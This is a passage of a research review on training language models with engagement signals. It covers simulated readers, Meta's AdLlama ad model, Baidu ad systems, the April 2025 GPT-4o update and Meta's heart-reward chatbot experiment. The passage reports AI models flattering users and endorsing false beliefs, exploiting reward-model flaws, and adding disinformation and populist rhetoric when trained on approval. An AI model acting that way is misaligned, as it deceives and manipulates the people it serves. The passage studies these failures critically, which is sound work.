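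They also tried a reward model that knew which Reddit community a comment came from and when its author had posted it. It predicted votes better than the first reward model, but one of the two language models they trained with it became more toxic than it had been before training, scoring 0.100 compared with 0.058. Training with the first reward model had lowered the same language model's toxicity to 0.041. A developer therefore can't assume that the most accurate reward model will produce the least toxic language model. The correlations for X, Bluesky and Mastodon show how well Törnberg's models predict engagement, but not what a language model trained with them would write.

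## Language models trained to win over simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write posts that readers would like, then examined the posts. Language models also played the readers, choosing between texts. Simulated readers can judge thousands of drafts that no person has seen. But the model being trained learns the simulated readers' preferences, which may differ from people's, particularly when a text is sad or angry.

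### The writers and their readers

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two freely available models with about 8 billion parameters each, wrote posts about news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Training used 1,024 articles, and testing used another 1,024. Their instructions were to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

GPT-4o mini simulated the readers by playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. As each character, it read two posts about the same article, commented on them and chose the one the character would "like". This choice imitates an approval signal, but it was forced, whereas a real person could scroll past both posts.

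El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the post that most readers chose, together with the reasoning the writer produced before it, and trains the writer to imitate both. Text feedback does the same but also trains the writer to predict the readers' comments, because a vote shows only which post won, while a comment may show why. Training with text feedback minimises

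−log P(winning post | article) − λ × Σ log P(comments of reader i | article, both posts)

P is the probability that the writer assigns to a text, and the sum (Σ) runs over the 20 readers. El and Zou set λ, the weight on the comments, to 1. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the first term.

Training a model to imitate winning drafts changes it only mildly. With two drafts per article, even ideal training only doubles the probability of a draft that always wins, so the gains were modest. After rejection fine-tuning, the simulated readers preferred Qwen's posts to those of the original Qwen 55.4% of the time, and Llama's 52.8% of the time. With text feedback, the figures were 57.5% and 52.4%. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the abstract that El and Zou presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 is the difference between Qwen's 57.5% and an even split, not an increase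 in likes.

El and Zou also tried GPT-4o mini as the writer, so that the same model wrote the posts and simulated the readers. It won 51.7% of comparisons after rejection fine-tuning and 49.0% after text feedback. Perhaps its untrained posts were already the kind it picks when simulating readers.

### What changed in the writing

El and Zou had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, check the posts for harmful changes. They ran a similar experiment on election campaigns, in which the models wrote short speeches for real candidates and simulated voters chose between them. The table gives the share of texts with each problem and, in brackets, the relative change.

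| Problem | Writer | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Harmful encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Harmful encouragement in posts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |
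| Populism in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| Populism in speeches | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |

The relative changes make some small differences look large. Llama's 39.8% rise in harmful encouragement amounts to about four more posts in 1,024, and Qwen's 16.3% rise to about three. GPT-4o was also unreliable at detecting harmful encouragement, missing four of the ten posts that people considered harmful.

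The change in disinformation was larger. With text feedback, the number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 for Qwen and fell from about 80 to 57 for Llama. But the check for disinformation covered only numbers and other quantities that were not in the article, so it would miss a made-up quotation and flag a correct figure from another source.

A second experiment with different simulated readers helps show which changes are dependable. These readers had no biographies, only an age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home. Before training, each model should have produced disinformation at about the same rate in both experiments, since its instructions did not mention the audience. Yet Qwen's initial rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's rate of 5.53% after training is close to the lower of its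 two initial rates, so much of its apparent improvement may be chance.

Qwen's increase in disinformation with text feedback is more convincing, because the rate reached 4.79% with both audiences. With rejection fine-tuning, however, its disinformation fell slightly for the second audience, from 2.70% to 2.38%. Harmful encouragement did not rise consistently either. For the second audience, it fell in three of the four comparisons and barely changed in the other.

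El and Zou use posts about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, to illustrate the problem. The source article reported at least 78 deaths. Before training, the model's post gave no number. After rejection fine-tuning, the model correctly wrote "at least 78", and after training with text feedback it wrote 80. The check counted the figure of 80 as disinformation, but the model may have rounded the number, and one example cannot show a general tendency to exaggerate tragedies.

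### Populism without a measure of anger

Populism is the closest of these measures to provocative text. GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". In one example, the untrained model's text called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while both trained versions produced text attacking "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Human readers also tend to share posts about their political opponents, so the simulated voters' preferences may have been fairly realistic in this respect.

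Populism rose in all eight comparisons, across both writers, both training methods and both audiences. This is the most consistent result relevant to provocation. But a populist phrase like "fight for the people" need not insult anyone, and people expect more combative language in a campaign speech than in a post about tennis. The simulated voters were also choosing which candidate to support, not what to like or share.

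El and Zou did not measure anger, disgust or sadness in the posts, so their experiment can't show whether the trained models became provocative or began to avoid sadness. Researchers comparing emotion before and after training would have to examine each subject separately, because a model might become more cheerful about sport and more mournful about disasters, leaving the average unchanged.

The only test with human judges covered a third task, writing sales pitches for electronic goods. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one written after. People chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This shows that training on a simulated audience can improve a text's appeal to people. It gives little reason to expect simulated and real readers to agree as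 closely about sad or angry posts, since few people buy a product like a watch case because its description stirs strong emotion.

### What simulated readers prefer to share

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* tests more directly which emotions language models prefer in posts. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked three models how willing they would be to share posts about 20 invented public events, from −2 to 2. For each event, there were posts expressing liking, happiness, surprise, sadness, fear, disgust or anger, as well as posts without emotion.

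When ChatGPT saw all eight kinds of post together, it was less willing to share posts expressing sadness, disgust or anger than unemotional ones, and more willing to share posts expressing liking, happiness or surprise. When it saw one post at a time, only disgust clearly lowered its willingness, and sadness, fear and anger made no clear difference. Training on pairs of drafts resembles the first setting, because the simulated reader can compare a sadder text with a less sad one.

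Bian and colleagues also scored the posts with VADER, which estimates how positive or negative a text is from its words. Across the eight kinds of post, the correlation between the average score and ChatGPT's average willingness to share was 0.989, so ChatGPT ranked the emotions almost exactly by how positive they sounded. A model trained on such judgments would probably avoid sadness and write rather blandly.

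This preference resembles that of the people who retweeted COVID-19 science, but not that of the people who shared Mexican election news or the English vaccine tweets. Bian and colleagues did not ask people to rate the same posts, so their experiment cannot show how much ChatGPT's preference differed from human readers'.

Simulated readers who prefer pleasant wording may still reward provocation. Voters simulated by GPT-4o mini chose more populist speeches, even though such speeches often attack someone. A candidate who promises to fight for the people may sound determined and hopeful, and a simulated reader could reward that tone along with the attack.

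### Whether simulated readers can predict real ones

The emotional preferences of simulated readers would matter less if these readers usually made the same choices as real people. *Can LLMs Simulate Social Media Engagement?* (Qiu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini could predict if a user had retweeted a popular tweet about COVID-19 vaccines from autumn 2020, quoted it or written a new tweet on the same subject. The three actions were equally common in the test, so guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 33.8% of the time when given only the tweet and 42.2% when also given information about the user.

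A version of BERT, a much smaller model, reached 57.1% after training on examples of what users had done. BERT also had information about the users, so 42.2% is the fairer figure to compare it with. All the users had responded in some way, so the test did not measure whether GPT-4o mini could tell a popular tweet from an unpopular one. Still, the test used the model that played El and Zou's readers and covered the subject of the original vaccine study, and the model did poorly.

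Newer models do better on a task closer to choosing between drafts. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) tested models on 2,892 pairs of headlines from Upworthy's experiments, each pair with a clear winner in clicks. Without training on clicks, the base Qwen3-8B picked the winner 53.7% of the time when asked which headline it would click as a reader. Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 picked the winner 72.1% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier Upworthy headlines, Qwen reached 86.5%.

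The untrained Qwen tended to choose headlines with a question mark, although these usually got fewer clicks than their rivals. A model trained to write headlines that Qwen picks would therefore learn to ask questions that put real readers off. The trained Qwen had learned from results on the same website, so it might do worse elsewhere. But the experiment shows that training a model on what people did can remove a systematic mistake about human taste.

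Jung and An did not test emotion in this way. Upworthy's headlines would suit such a test because Robertson and colleagues found that sad ones got more clicks and joyful ones fewer. If simulated readers preferred the joyful headlines, their taste would be the opposite of real readers'.

For likes, Jung and An used pairs of short videos. Claude Sonnet, another Anthropic model, had not learned from the audience and picked the more liked video from the titles 60.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a version of Qwen trained on likes. A rule based only on the videos' length was right 68.6% of the time, though likes on videos depend on much more than text.

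### Characters and real histories

Giving simulated readers different characters made their predictions worse in a test with Upworthy headlines. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared ten invented readers with an ordinary reader who had no particular background. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the best headline 42.0% of the time with the ten characters and 61.7% with the ordinary reader. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 39.1% and 54.8%.

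Maiorano tested only one set of characters, and a less carefully controlled comparison on Reddit favoured them. Maiorano's result still raises doubts about El and Zou's 20 characters, whose biographies have little to do with who reads news posts on social media.

Information about real people seems more useful. When Jung and An gave Claude Sonnet a person's past clicks, it picked the news article that the person clicked 38.1% of the time, up from 28.7%. That was about as often as a version of Qwen trained on clicks and given the same history. The simulated users in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), built from real behavioural data, correctly predicted the direction of 75–80% of the results in 40 experiments. Asking them to compare two options worked better than the other question formats, which is encouraging for El and Zou's method, but 40 experiments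 are too few for a precise estimate.

The evidence for predicting an individual's likes is weaker. In *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) gave 27 language models descriptions of 1,511 Serbian participants and asked the models to predict how each person would react to posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.29 at telling likes from dislikes. A simple classifier that learned from the words of the posts scored 0.36.

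Simulated users may also be too positive and too similar to one another. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, compared them with 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Real users took actions such as liking or buying in fewer than 10% of cases, and simulated users took them too often. In conversations with customer service, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while simulated users stayed mostly neutral or positive. Simulated users' habits also overlapped far more than real users' habits did.

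Forcing readers to choose between two posts avoids the first problem, since every reader gives exactly one like, but the readers remain as alike as before. A model that writes politely may not prefer polite texts, but Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with ChatGPT's reluctance to share posts that express anger or disgust. *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs* (2025) likewise reports that extreme emotion is often weaker in social media data written by language models than in real data.

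Simulated users may respond to a change in the same direction as people but not to the same extent, as they did to an intervention described in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). Those simulated users also gave 70% of their engagement to the first three posts in the feed. A developer who trains a model on such users' choices should therefore vary the order of the drafts they see, so that the model isn't rewarded for a draft's position.

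### What happens to a sad draft

The effect on sadness depends on how often a sad draft beats a less sad one about the same subject. Suppose a share p of a model's drafts are openly sad, and a sad draft has a chance w of beating a less sad one. With two random drafts per article and ideal imitation of the winners, the new share of sad posts is

p² + 2p(1 − p)w

The first term covers pairs in which both drafts are sad, so a sad draft always wins. The second covers mixed pairs.

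In an invented example, half of the drafts about a funeral are openly sad, and each of 20 simulated readers has a 60% chance of choosing the less sad draft. If they choose independently and the developer breaks ties at random, the majority vote amplifies this mild preference, and the less sad draft wins about 81% of the pairs in which only one draft is openly sad. One round of training then reduces the share of sad drafts from 50% to about 34%, and a second would reduce it to about 20%.

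If the 20 readers always agreed, the less sad draft would win only 60% of the mixed pairs, and the first round would reduce the share to 45%. One model plays all the readers, so their votes probably agree more often than independent votes would. The real effect would then lie between the two figures.

Human readers could push the same writer in the opposite direction. If 20 independent readers each had a 60% chance of sharing the sadder draft rather than the other, the first round would raise the proportion of sad posts to about 66%. A developer who used simulated readers to predict shares could therefore end up with a model that avoids sadness, even though training on real shares would have made its writing sadder.

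This conflict is less likely for likes, which El and Zou asked their simulated readers to give. If human readers also like sad posts less, the reactions of a simulated audience that dislikes sadness would match theirs in direction, though perhaps not in size. Even when sharing, human readers do not always favour sad posts.

Before using a simulated audience, developers can test it on pairs of texts for which they already have human reactions. They can also replace it with a model of real readers. In *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past reposts to estimate how likely a particular user was to repost a particular text, then simulated how far each new version of a post would spread from follower to follower. They used the results to compare prompts for language models rather than to train a model to write, but a developer could use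 the same estimates as a reward.

### When the readers really are AI agents

A simulated audience is a substitute for people, but language models are now the actual readers of some texts. El and Zou give the example of an AI assistant that shops for its owner and reads sales pitches written by another model. In that case, the writer needs to learn what language models prefer, even if no human shares that preference.

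The largest public example is Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents, programs that use language models to act on their own, can post there. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the site's upvotes, downvotes and "karma", a reputation score for each agent. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), more than two million agents had registered.

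*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments written between January and May on Moltbook, a social network of AI agents. Negative posts averaged 1.54 comments, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. An audience of AI agents therefore does not always reward pleasant writing.

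As with human readers, the effect on tone depends on which signal is rewarded. Suppose a developer used the logarithm of expected comments as the reward for a model that started with the same mix of posts as Moltbook's agents. With β at 1, ideal training would raise the proportion of negative posts from 8% to 24%. With β at 0.1, almost all the posts would be negative. If the developer instead based the reward on asking ChatGPT which posts it would share, training would probably lower the proportion of negative posts.

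The comments do not show that agents enjoy negative posts. A post about a software failure, for example, may count as negative and attract replies with solutions. Of the replies to negative posts or comments, 53% were neutral and only 30% were negative. Ben chaabane and colleagues also did not separate sadness from anger, so more negative posts could mean either more provocation or more gloom. The results do not represent all registered agents, since only about 20,000 wrote comments.

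Upvotes would be closer to likes, but Ben chaabane and colleagues did not analyse them. The votes may also reflect the instructions people give their agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one set, which directs agents to find three interesting posts among the newest 25, comment on them, and upvote everything they "genuinely find interesting". An instruction to upvote whatever is useful or kind could change which posts get the most upvotes, even if the posts and models stayed the same.

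Agents may also copy one another's votes. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) found that agents' engagement in a simulated social network varied with signs of a post's popularity. A few early upvotes could therefore attract more, as they can among people. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) questions whether activity on Moltbook is more than a thin imitation of human conversation. A developer could train a model to succeed there, but would have little reason to expect the same writing to succeed with people.

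## Meta's advertising model trained on clicks

Advertising platforms already record the reactions of enormous numbers of real people, not simulated readers. In 2024 Meta tested AdLlama, a language model trained on Facebook users' clicks, with nearly 35,000 advertisers. A click may mean that someone wants the advertised product, or only that the wording made them curious. Unlike a like or a share, it doesn't express approval or pass the text on.

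AdLlama suggests variations on the ad text that an advertiser types into Meta's Ads Manager. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, call their training method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

### From clicks to preference pairs

Before Meta offered AI-written text, advertisers could enter several versions of their own wording for one advertisement. Jiang and colleagues collected these versions, keeping English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views on Facebook. They then paired versions of the same advertisement and labeled the more clicked one the winner, which produced about 7 million pairs.

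Many of the labels must be wrong. If one version has a true click rate of 3.3%, the other has 3.0%, and each gets 2,000 views, the better version would get more clicks only about 70% of the time. The labels also leave out the margin, so a lucky win counts as much as a large one.

The reward model learns by minimising, on average over the pairs,

−log P(winner beats loser)

P is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model gives to the winner. The loss is about 0.69 if both texts get the same reward, and it falls towards zero as the winner's reward rises further above the loser's. The finished reward model was only 57% accurate, but even a perfect judge of advertising would get many pairs wrong because chance had decided them.

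### What the pairing controls for

Comparing two versions of the same advertisement removes the largest problem in the studies of tweets, which is that the tweets differ in subject and author. Two versions of a sofa advertisement share the seller, the sofa and the photograph, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that they can attribute the difference in clicks directly to the text.

That claim is slightly too strong, because different people may have seen each version. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* describes the launch of the Facebook feature that produced the pairs. Facebook's system shows whichever combination of texts it predicts will do best. If it shows the version about a discount to keen bargain hunters, that version will get more clicks, and the reward model will attribute the extra clicks to the wording rather than the audience.

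Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that advertising platforms' experiments don't separate the effect of content from the effect of targeting. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured this problem in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare alternative advertisements or campaign settings. They compared the audiences within each test on traits such as age, sex and past activity. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

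The imbalance shrank considerably when Burtch and colleagues kept only tests in which both campaigns had identical settings, as the versions in Meta's training pairs did. But A/B tests divide people at random before targeting begins, and the feature that supplied Meta's pairs apparently did not, so it is unknown how much of the reward comes from targeting.

This hardly matters for Meta, since the same system will deliver the new advertisements, but it matters for anyone who wants to know whether readers prefer sad or angry wording. Upworthy's randomised headline tests are better evidence on that question. Even when advertisements are shown to readers at random, a warmer version may also mention free shipping, so any extra clicks may not be due to its tone.

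### Training the writer

AdLlama began as the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Meta first trained it to imitate rewritten advertisements. A larger Llama model wrote some of the rewrites and contractors wrote the others, following instructions such as "make clear", "empathize" and "pose as a question". This training produced the reference model. Meta's advertisers were already using an earlier version of it.

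Jiang and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, giving it human-written advertisements to rewrite. Besides the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, weighted by β, they subtracted α × length from the reward, where length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ignoring the β penalty, twenty extra tokens increase the final reward only if they raise the reward before penalties by more than 20α.

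The paper doesn't give β, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how far training could have moved the model. The effect depends heavily on that value. If the reward model gives one text a 57% chance of beating another, the gap in reward is log(0.57 / 0.43), or about 0.28. Ideal training would then multiply the odds of the favored text by about 1.3 if β were 1, and by about 17 if β were 0.1.

Even with the two penalties, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, while the reward kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to the model exploiting flaws in the reward model. They instead used a version from earlier in training, which they chose using a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human ratings.

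The second reward model can catch quirks that the first one learned by accident. It would not catch a preference for clickbait, because it was also trained on clicks, and if insults attracted clicks in one half of the data, they presumably did in the other half too. The human raters might have objected, but the paper doesn't say what they were asked to look for. It also doesn't describe any check on whether the rewrites were true.

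### Ten weeks on Facebook

The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the other 17,632 the reference model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad versions in total.

| | Reference model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate, adjusted | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
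| Click-through rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
| Versions created per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

Click-through rate is clicks divided by views. The paper's main result is the adjusted figure, which controls for each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, budget, industry and experience. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, and the p-value is 0.03. The model almost certainly did not lower the click-through rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

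The gain is only an indirect measure of how much better AdLlama writes. Jiang and colleagues counted clicks on all of each advertiser's ads created to prompt an immediate action such as a purchase, including ads with no AI-written text. Only about a quarter of the advertisers had used Meta's text tool in the months before the test, so the effect on AI-written texts may have been larger than 6.7%. But advertisers with AdLlama also ran more versions of each ad. This gave Facebook's system more texts to choose from, which could have raised clicks even if the average text was no better.

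### Emotion went unmeasured

Jiang and colleagues report no measure of emotion, so the test can't show whether AdLlama became provocative or began to avoid sadness. The only changes in style they mention are the drift towards long texts and the repetition late in training. They list following an advertiser's instructions about tone as future work.

Meta's developer guide, *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, includes an example of what the company's text tool writes, though the example doesn't show what AdLlama's training changed. The sample advertisement reads "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price", and one suggested replacement is "Get your dream LED TV at an unbeatable price!" The replacement is more cheerful than the original. It also promises more, because "unbeatable" implies that no one sells the TV for less.

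Meta could easily make the missing measurement because it has both models. Researchers could have AdLlama and the reference model rewrite the same advertisements, then ask readers to rate each rewrite for insult, anger, disgust and sadness without telling them which model wrote it. If 2% of the reference model's texts were insulting, the researchers would need about 1,140 independent texts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 4% in AdLlama's texts.

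The choice of advertisements to sample matters more than the number. Retailers and professional services made up about a third of the advertisers in the test, and few of them would want a sad advertisement. A sample meant to detect a loss of sadness should include many advertisements from hospices, funeral directors and disaster appeals. Researchers should also compare the drafts with the texts that advertisers selected and with those that Facebook showed most often. If the drafts were angrier but the selected texts were not, the advertisers would have filtered out the added anger.

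### Newer systems and the pull towards exaggeration

Meta has published no later test of AdLlama's writing. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (Nikulkov, 2025), a conference talk by one of AdLlama's developers, presented the same method as a way to adapt general models to particular tasks. The tested model is now old, and Social Media Today reported that Meta planned to move the text tool to Llama 3.

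The closest follow-ups come from Baidu, the Chinese search company, and they measure something Meta's paper left out. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write search advertisements that lead to conversions, meaning purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants. They added the parts of the reward one at a time and compared the results after 150 training steps:

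| Reward | Predicted conversion rate | Correctness, relevance and low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| Correctness, relevance and low risk added | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full system | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding the model for conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the texts much less accurate, relevant or safe to publish. Restoring those qualities removed most of the gain. Some of the lost gain may not have been real, since the model was exploiting the same predictions used to measure its success. The full system still raised conversions by 9.2% over the older production model in live use.

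Its risk penalty covers exaggerated and misleading claims, which are more likely than insults to be profitable for a seller. El and Zou's experiments with simulated buyers also raised the concern that competition for customers makes sales text deceptive.

A second Baidu system suggests that ad text can be made more honest with little loss in predicted clicks. In *INTERACTOR*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined predicted clicks with checks for useful information and for consistency with the advertiser's web page. Their model writes a draft, receives written criticism and revises. Between the second-to-last and last versions, the share of texts consistent with the page rose from 79.8% to 87.2%, while the predicted click rate fell from 12.5% to 12.4%.

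In one case, a draft ad for electric pianos promised free shipping, which the seller's page did not mention. The model removed this claim after the criticism pointed it out, but the final version still announced a limited-time discount, which the quoted page does not mention either. A language model assigns the consistency scores using the same criteria as the training reward, so the scores may miss the same errors as the reward.

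*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) relies less on predictions. It uses a model trained on past tests to guide the writing of candidates, then selects among them with a live test. A reward model as unreliable as Meta's is better suited to shortlisting candidates than to picking the winner. But the live test would still depend on readers' clicks, so a provocative text that actually won clicks would survive.

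None of these papers reports a measure of anger, disgust or sadness.

### The advertiser as a check on tone

An advertiser has a strong reason to reject provocative text. If an ad written by AdLlama insults a bookshop's customers, the bookshop loses them, even if more people click. Unlike someone who posts an angry tweet, the advertiser also pays for clicks, directly or through its budget, and a click is worth little if the person arrives annoyed and leaves.

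Advertisers in the live test created more versions when they had AdLlama, which is weak evidence that the model did not become noticeably offensive. *R³* (2026), a system that rewrites advertisements to comply with a platform's rules, provides a little more evidence that advertisers judge the text they are given. In a three-day live test, it raised the rate at which advertisers adopted rewrites by 21% compared with a simpler model that changed the texts by a similar amount.

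The check also works before training begins. Jiang and colleagues trained their reward model on texts that advertisers had written and paid to run, which probably contained few insults. The model would have had little chance to learn that insults attract clicks, even if they do.

AdLlama's reward doesn't depend on whether an advertiser would choose the text. Jiang and colleagues suggest weighting the click-through rate by the chance that an advertiser would select the text. Suppose an insulting draft gets 20% more clicks than a polite one, but advertisers choose it a tenth as often. Its weighted score would be 0.12 times the polite draft's (1.2 × 0.1), so training would discourage it.

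The same weighting would do much less to preserve sadness. If a slightly too cheerful draft for a hospice gets 20% more clicks than a sadder one and advertisers choose it 90% as often, its score is 1.08 times as high, and training would favour it. Advertisers can easily spot an insult in a list of suggestions, but a small loss of seriousness is harder to notice, and many would welcome it.

Some advertisers want to provoke. A political campaign may gain more from an attack on its opponents than it loses by offending them. The industries listed in Meta's test include neither politics nor charities, though some advertisers of these kinds may be among those marked "other" or "unlisted". The result is therefore weak evidence about the advertisers with the most to gain from anger or grief.

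Advertising rules block some texts that advertisers would be willing to publish. Jiang and colleagues don't describe how Meta's rules affected AdLlama's texts, but Wei and colleagues describe Baidu's screening in detail. It uses trained models and more than 100 rules, and is stricter about health and finance. Each day it deletes 4.3% of the generated health descriptions and 2.7% of the financial ones. It also removed all of the more than 10,000 texts that people had marked as unsuitable. Such rules mainly target false or harmful claims, so they can miss a text that is true and legal but needlessly irritating.

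Meta makes advertisers responsible for previewing AI-written text and gives no warranty that it is accurate. Advertisers who use Meta's programming interface instead of its website have less control. If they dislike one of the suggestions, Meta instructs them to create the advertisement again without the text tool. These checks depend on how carefully advertisers read, and an agency with hundreds of advertisements to publish might let a doubtful line through.

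Meta is also automating more of the work. In June 2026 it began rolling out tools for generating and testing advertising text (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Advertisers will need to supply only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). If advertisers approve every draft without reading it, an insulting draft will be as likely to be selected as a polite one, so weighting clicks by the chance of selection will no longer restrain the model.

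## Chatbots trained on ratings and continued conversation

An advertiser can reject an offensive line before customers see it, but a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user, and usually nobody else sees it. The user can rate the answer, ask for a different one, write back or leave, and developers have used all of these reactions as reward signals.

### A private reader instead of an audience

People may share an attack on the other party partly to show their followers which side they are on, but a chatbot user has no such audience. The user gives such an attack a thumbs-up only if they enjoy it or find it useful.

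Privacy also removes some restraints on what people rate highly. A person who would be embarrassed to like a cruel joke in public can give it a thumbs-up in a chat. They can also give sad news a thumbs-up without friends mistaking it for approval of the news. If the risk of being misread is why sad posts get fewer likes, training on private ratings should discourage sadness less than training on public likes would.

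Every reader of a post sees the same words, but a chatbot can adapt its reply to a user's request and to any mood, problem or family the user has described. Training can therefore teach a model to use one tone with a lonely widower and another with a student in a hurry.

Ratings of answers are harder to interpret than likes on jokes. Someone may give a letter of condolence a thumbs-up because they like its tone, or only because it got the names right. A pleasant tone can also raise the rating of a poor answer. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), in *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. People often ask a chatbot things they can't check, so they may rate a warm but mistaken answer higher than a curt correction.

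### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot that went wrong after training on ratings is an update to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ran ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains a model by scoring its answers on several signals, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,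 which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 0.5 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.05 overall. If the weight is 0.5, it trails by 0.05. With β at 0.01, ideal training would multiply the odds of the frank answer by about 148 at the lower weight and divide them by the same factor at the higher one.

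The updated model complimented users, but according to OpenAI it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A reward that favoured only cheerful wording would not have this effect. A user who is furious with a colleague may like a reply that shares the fury, and a despondent user may like one that agrees that everything is hopeless. Private approval may therefore reward a model for matching the user's emotion, so that the same training makes its replies angrier for some users and gloomier for others.

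OpenAI published no counts of angry or gloomy answers and did not test the thumbs signal separately from the other changes. It called its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones required before a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the model and seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, so whatever the new reward had encouraged was likely to score well. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

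By Sunday 27 April the company knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The company did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still described as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release.

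### What hearts did to Meta's chatbot

Meta has published a cleaner experiment, in which only the weight on users' approval changed. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

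| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

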